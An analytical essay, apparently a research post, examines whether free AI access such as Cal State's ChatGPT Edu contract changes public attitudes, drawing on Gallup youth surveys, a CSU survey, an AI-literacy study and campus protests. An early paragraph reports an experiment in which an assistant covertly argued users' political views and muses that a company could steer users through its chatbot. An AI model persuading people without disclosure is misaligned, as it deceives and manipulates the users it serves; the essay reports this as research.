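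*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) suggests a third possibility, that people lose interest. It followed 114 people for more than a year. They rated themselves as more dependent on AI over time, but their positive and negative attitudes towards it both weakened. The average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65. Both the group and the changes were small. But if the pattern is common, AI companies might face less criticism because their users have stopped thinking much about AI, just as most people rarely think about their electricity supplier.

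A company might also try to persuade its users directly through the chatbot, but this could be difficult. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an assistant tried to change people's views on universal basic income without telling them. It argued for the policy to opponents and against it to supporters, and had little effect on either group. People may have firmer opinions on basic income than on AI regulation, so what a chatbot says about its own maker could still have more influence.

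Nobody seems to have run the most useful experiment, which would be to give a random half of a large group free AI for a year and then ask everyone about specific laws, such as one that would make an AI company pay damages when its chatbot gives a pupil dangerous advice.

### Young Americans are using AI and getting angrier

Gallup's survey covers Americans aged 14 to 29. In early 2026, 51% of them used AI at least weekly, compared with 47% in Gallup (2025). The increase is small enough to be chance. Their feelings changed much more:

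| AI makes me feel | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% |

In 2026, 18% of daily users said AI made them angry, compared with 59% of people who never used it. This gap seems to support the idea that use makes people accept AI, but daily users also became less enthusiastic over the previous year. The share who felt excited fell by 18 points, to 44%, and the share who felt hopeful fell by 11 points, to 38%. Their anger and anxiety did not change significantly.

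Some daily users in 2026 weren't daily users in 2025. If some enthusiasts had cut back while reluctant students took up AI for coursework, the average among daily users could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. This probably explains only part of the drop, because the share of young people using AI every day stayed about the same. Gallup's samples also differed slightly, with nearly 3,500 people aged 13 to 28 in 2025 and 1,572 aged 14 to 29 in 2026.

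Some of the new doubts concern things that users can check for themselves. The share who agreed that AI helps them finish work faster fell by 10 points to 56%, and the share who thought it could speed up learning fell by 7 points to 46%. These declines are surprising because the products are improving. People may have expected too much at first, or learned how long it takes to check an answer.

Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski offers two explanations for Gen Z's anger about AI that have little to do with using chatbots. In *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (Axios, 2026), he says the anger may come from worse prospects for entry-level workers, since the oldest people surveyed were the angriest. Among those with jobs, 48% thought AI's workplace risks outweighed its benefits, up from 37%. He also suspects that people who grew up hearing about the harms of social media now distrust AI as well, according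 to *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (Route Fifty, 2026).

During the same year, the share of pupils who could reach AI tools from a school computer rose from 36% to 49%. More access evidently didn't prevent the change in mood, but these figures can't show whether it contributed. Gallup could find out more by comparing how feelings changed among pupils whose schools began supplying AI and those whose schools didn't.

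### What 94,060 people at Cal State said

CSU's survey is the largest source on a university that gave everyone access to AI. SDSU researchers surveyed the system's 22 campuses in autumn 2025 and received replies from 94,060 people: 80,626 students, 6,085 faculty and 7,349 staff. The headline figures suggest a community that uses AI heavily and has serious doubts about it. Among students, 84% used ChatGPT and 82% worried about AI's effect on job security.

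About 64% of students said AI had positively affected their learning, while 65% were sceptical about its benefits for education. If the same students answered both questions, at least 29% held both views. The two views are compatible, since a student may learn more statistics with ChatGPT's help and still think her classmates use it to avoid learning the subject.

CSU invited more than 470,000 students and 61,000 employees, according to eCampus News (2026), so the response rate was about 18%. Even a large sample can mislead if the people who replied differ from those who didn't. For example, if 82% of the students who replied were worried about jobs, but only 60% of the others were, the figure for all students would be about 64%. CSU warns that the results may not represent everyone, but David Goldberg, one of the survey's designers, told NPR that the respondents were a "pretty good representation"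 of different subjects and demographic groups.

SDSU probably has too much influence on the totals. SDSU's *AI Survey* reports 16,396 responses from that campus in autumn 2025, a response rate of 38%. This implies that about 43,000 people were invited at SDSU, 8% of everyone CSU invited, but they supplied 17% of the replies. The campus had also promoted AI and discussed rules for it since 2023, so its students may have thought about the subject more than most.

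The survey had no question about whether people agreed with the OpenAI contract, which is its biggest limitation here, but both sides have used it anyway. CSU's chief information officer, Ed Clark, cites the majorities who reported benefits as evidence of strong support for AI. A petition against the contract, hosted by Action Network, cites polling on students' worries about creativity and the environment. A student could report both benefits and worries without having an opinion on the contract or knowing that it exists. The Cal State Student Association says many students didn't know they could use ChatGPT Edu.

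The association also mentions a student-run campus survey in which 56% of respondents opposed CSU's adoption of AI, often because of environmental harm. This survey's question is more relevant, but students with strong opinions are the most likely to respond, so the result is a poor guide to the views of all 470,000 students.

No system-wide survey was done before the contract, so it is impossible to say what free access changed. ChatGPT use in the later survey was only slightly higher than SDSU had reported for its own students before the free accounts arrived. CSU may therefore have changed who pays for a chatbot, or which version a minority of students use, more than how many students use one.

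### People who know less about AI want it more

People can use AI without understanding it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. One study compared 27 countries, and in another, undergraduates who scored lower on a test of AI knowledge were more inclined to use AI for their assignments.

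When the researchers asked 301 members of an online panel, 64% predicted the opposite, that people who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 senior managers they questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at knowledgeable customers.

Tully and colleagues attribute the result to a sense of magic. People who don't know how a language model works may be amazed that it can write a sympathetic letter, because they think this requires feelings, while those who know that it learned from patterns in text are less impressed. When the researchers varied the tasks in the last study, people who knew more about AI were keener than others to use it for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculations.

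In some ways, people who knew less about AI trusted it less. They thought it less capable and less ethical than knowledgeable people did, and they feared it more. This makes it hard to predict how teaching people about AI would affect public scrutiny. A good course might make students less eager to have a chatbot write their essays, but also less afraid of AI, which could weaken their support for strict laws. It might just as easily help them decide which laws to ask for.

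The researchers measured people's knowledge but did not assign anyone to learn more, so people who choose to study AI may differ in other ways, although one study accounted for general knowledge and readiness to adopt technology. The findings still give a company a possible reason to prefer users who are familiar with its product but don't understand it well. A free account can create such users without any training. By April 2026, only 0.7% of CSU's students had completed its voluntary AI training, compared with 16% of its faculty, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026).

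### The protest at San Diego State

On October 20, 2026, students protested at SDSU's student union and called on CSU to cancel its contract with OpenAI. Their signs expressed a wide range of concerns about AI (Hyson, 2026, *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*). Six days earlier, members of Students for Quality Education had gathered outside the administration building at CSU's Chico campus. *‘OpenAI is a scam’* (Vasek, 2026) described that rally as part of statewide demonstrations.

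The protest at SDSU is some evidence that giving people AI does not reliably make them accept it. The university and OpenAI had held an "OpenAI Day" there in April 2025, when 265 people attended sessions that included training in building custom versions of ChatGPT (SDSU's *OpenAI Day*). First-year students also had to learn to use AI. But the protesters were only some of SDSU's tens of thousands of students, and the rest may accept AI or be indifferent to it.

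The October protests continued a campaign that had failed in the spring. In April, opponents demonstrated at 11 CSU campuses, according to the University Times. At Chico, they demanded that CSU let the contract expire (The Orion (2026)). CSU renewed it the following month. The renewed contract lets CSU cancel each year, so CSU could still meet a demand to end it.

Critics of California State University's (CSU) purchase of ChatGPT Edu object to AI in general, to CSU's decision or to OpenAI. A petition argues that ChatGPT Edu is a general chatbot not designed specifically for education, and that CSU bought it during a budget crisis. A protest letter quoted by the University Times accuses OpenAI of aiding the Israeli military and increasing the surveillance of immigrants. A better chatbot would not resolve the letter's objections. CSU could meet the objections to OpenAI by buying Claude or Gemini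 instead, but a student who opposes data centres would still have the same reason to protest.

Protests and petitions are also weak evidence of how many people agree. Mills Rodrigo reported that more than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed the petition by March 2026, a number equal to about 0.3% of CSU's students and employees. But most people never sign petitions, so those who didn't sign can't be counted as supporters of the contract.

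### Did free ChatGPT cause the opposition?

The opposition could have grown out of people's experience with the free accounts. Using a chatbot put H off it, though NPR doesn't say whether she used CSU's version. People also had grievances about mixed rules. Piedmont Exedra reported that university tutors were struggling to advise students whose professors had accused them of cheating with the same kind of tools that CSU wanted them to learn. Katie Karroum, a vice president of the student association, said students were being treated like "test rats".

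But much of the criticism came before people had used the accounts. UC's faculty leaders objected in October 2026, more than a month before their agreement took effect. At CSU, Martha Kenney and Martha Lincoln, the professors behind the petition, told Xpress Magazine that they had been highly critical of AI's potential effects on teaching and work before they heard about the deal. About half of CSU's students and employees had not activated their accounts by the last count, and people can object to AI's environmental effects without having an account.

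Some students would probably have protested anyway, because anger about AI rose among young Americans generally, most of whom don't attend a university with a contract like CSU's. This national anger could explain why students were ready to protest, but not why they targeted the contract.

The contract gave critics something specific to oppose, because it had a price and an expiry date, and the chancellor could decide not to renew it. When a university buys ChatGPT, its students can ask why the money didn't go to teaching, but a student who regrets buying her own subscription can only cancel it. Kenney and Lincoln started their petition because the contract was about to end.

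CSU's size also attracted attention from journalists and lawmakers. The AAUP, an association of university professors, describes a *New York Times* article on OpenAI's hopes of making CSU students lifelong customers, and another in which students compared a summer AI course to "a timeshare presentation". In August 2025 a state assembly committee questioned CSU officials about the programme. Mike Fong, a member of the committee, later introduced a bill that would require CSU to train people in any AI product it gives them. This attention resulted from the purchase itself, regardless of how the chatbot affected its users.

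I think the contract focused existing opposition more than it created new opposition, though the evidence is mostly timing and the critics' own statements, so it is far from conclusive. How CSU bought ChatGPT may have mattered as much as the purchase itself. Karroum learned about the contract from a press release, and the Cal State Student Association complained that nobody had consulted it. *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (Melhado, 2026) reports a similar complaint from UC's faculty leaders. CSU replies that it consulted a committee that included students and faculty, and that the committee unanimously recommended the renewal.

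Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing three kinds of public university: those that bought a chatbot after wide consultation, those that bought one without it, and similar ones that didn't buy one. They could count protests, petitions and faculty resolutions about AI for two years before and after each purchase. If criticism grew equally at all three, the most likely cause would be national opinion. If it grew mainly at universities that bought a chatbot without consulting faculty, the lack of consultation would probably be the cause.

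A survey at UC could improve on CSU's. UC's agreement took effect only on December 1, 2026, so a survey this month could still record what most students and faculty think before they have used the new accounts much. It should include questions about the contract, specific laws and which chatbots people already use. Surveying the same people again before the agreement expires in December 2027 would show whose opinions had changed and whether those people had used ChatGPT.
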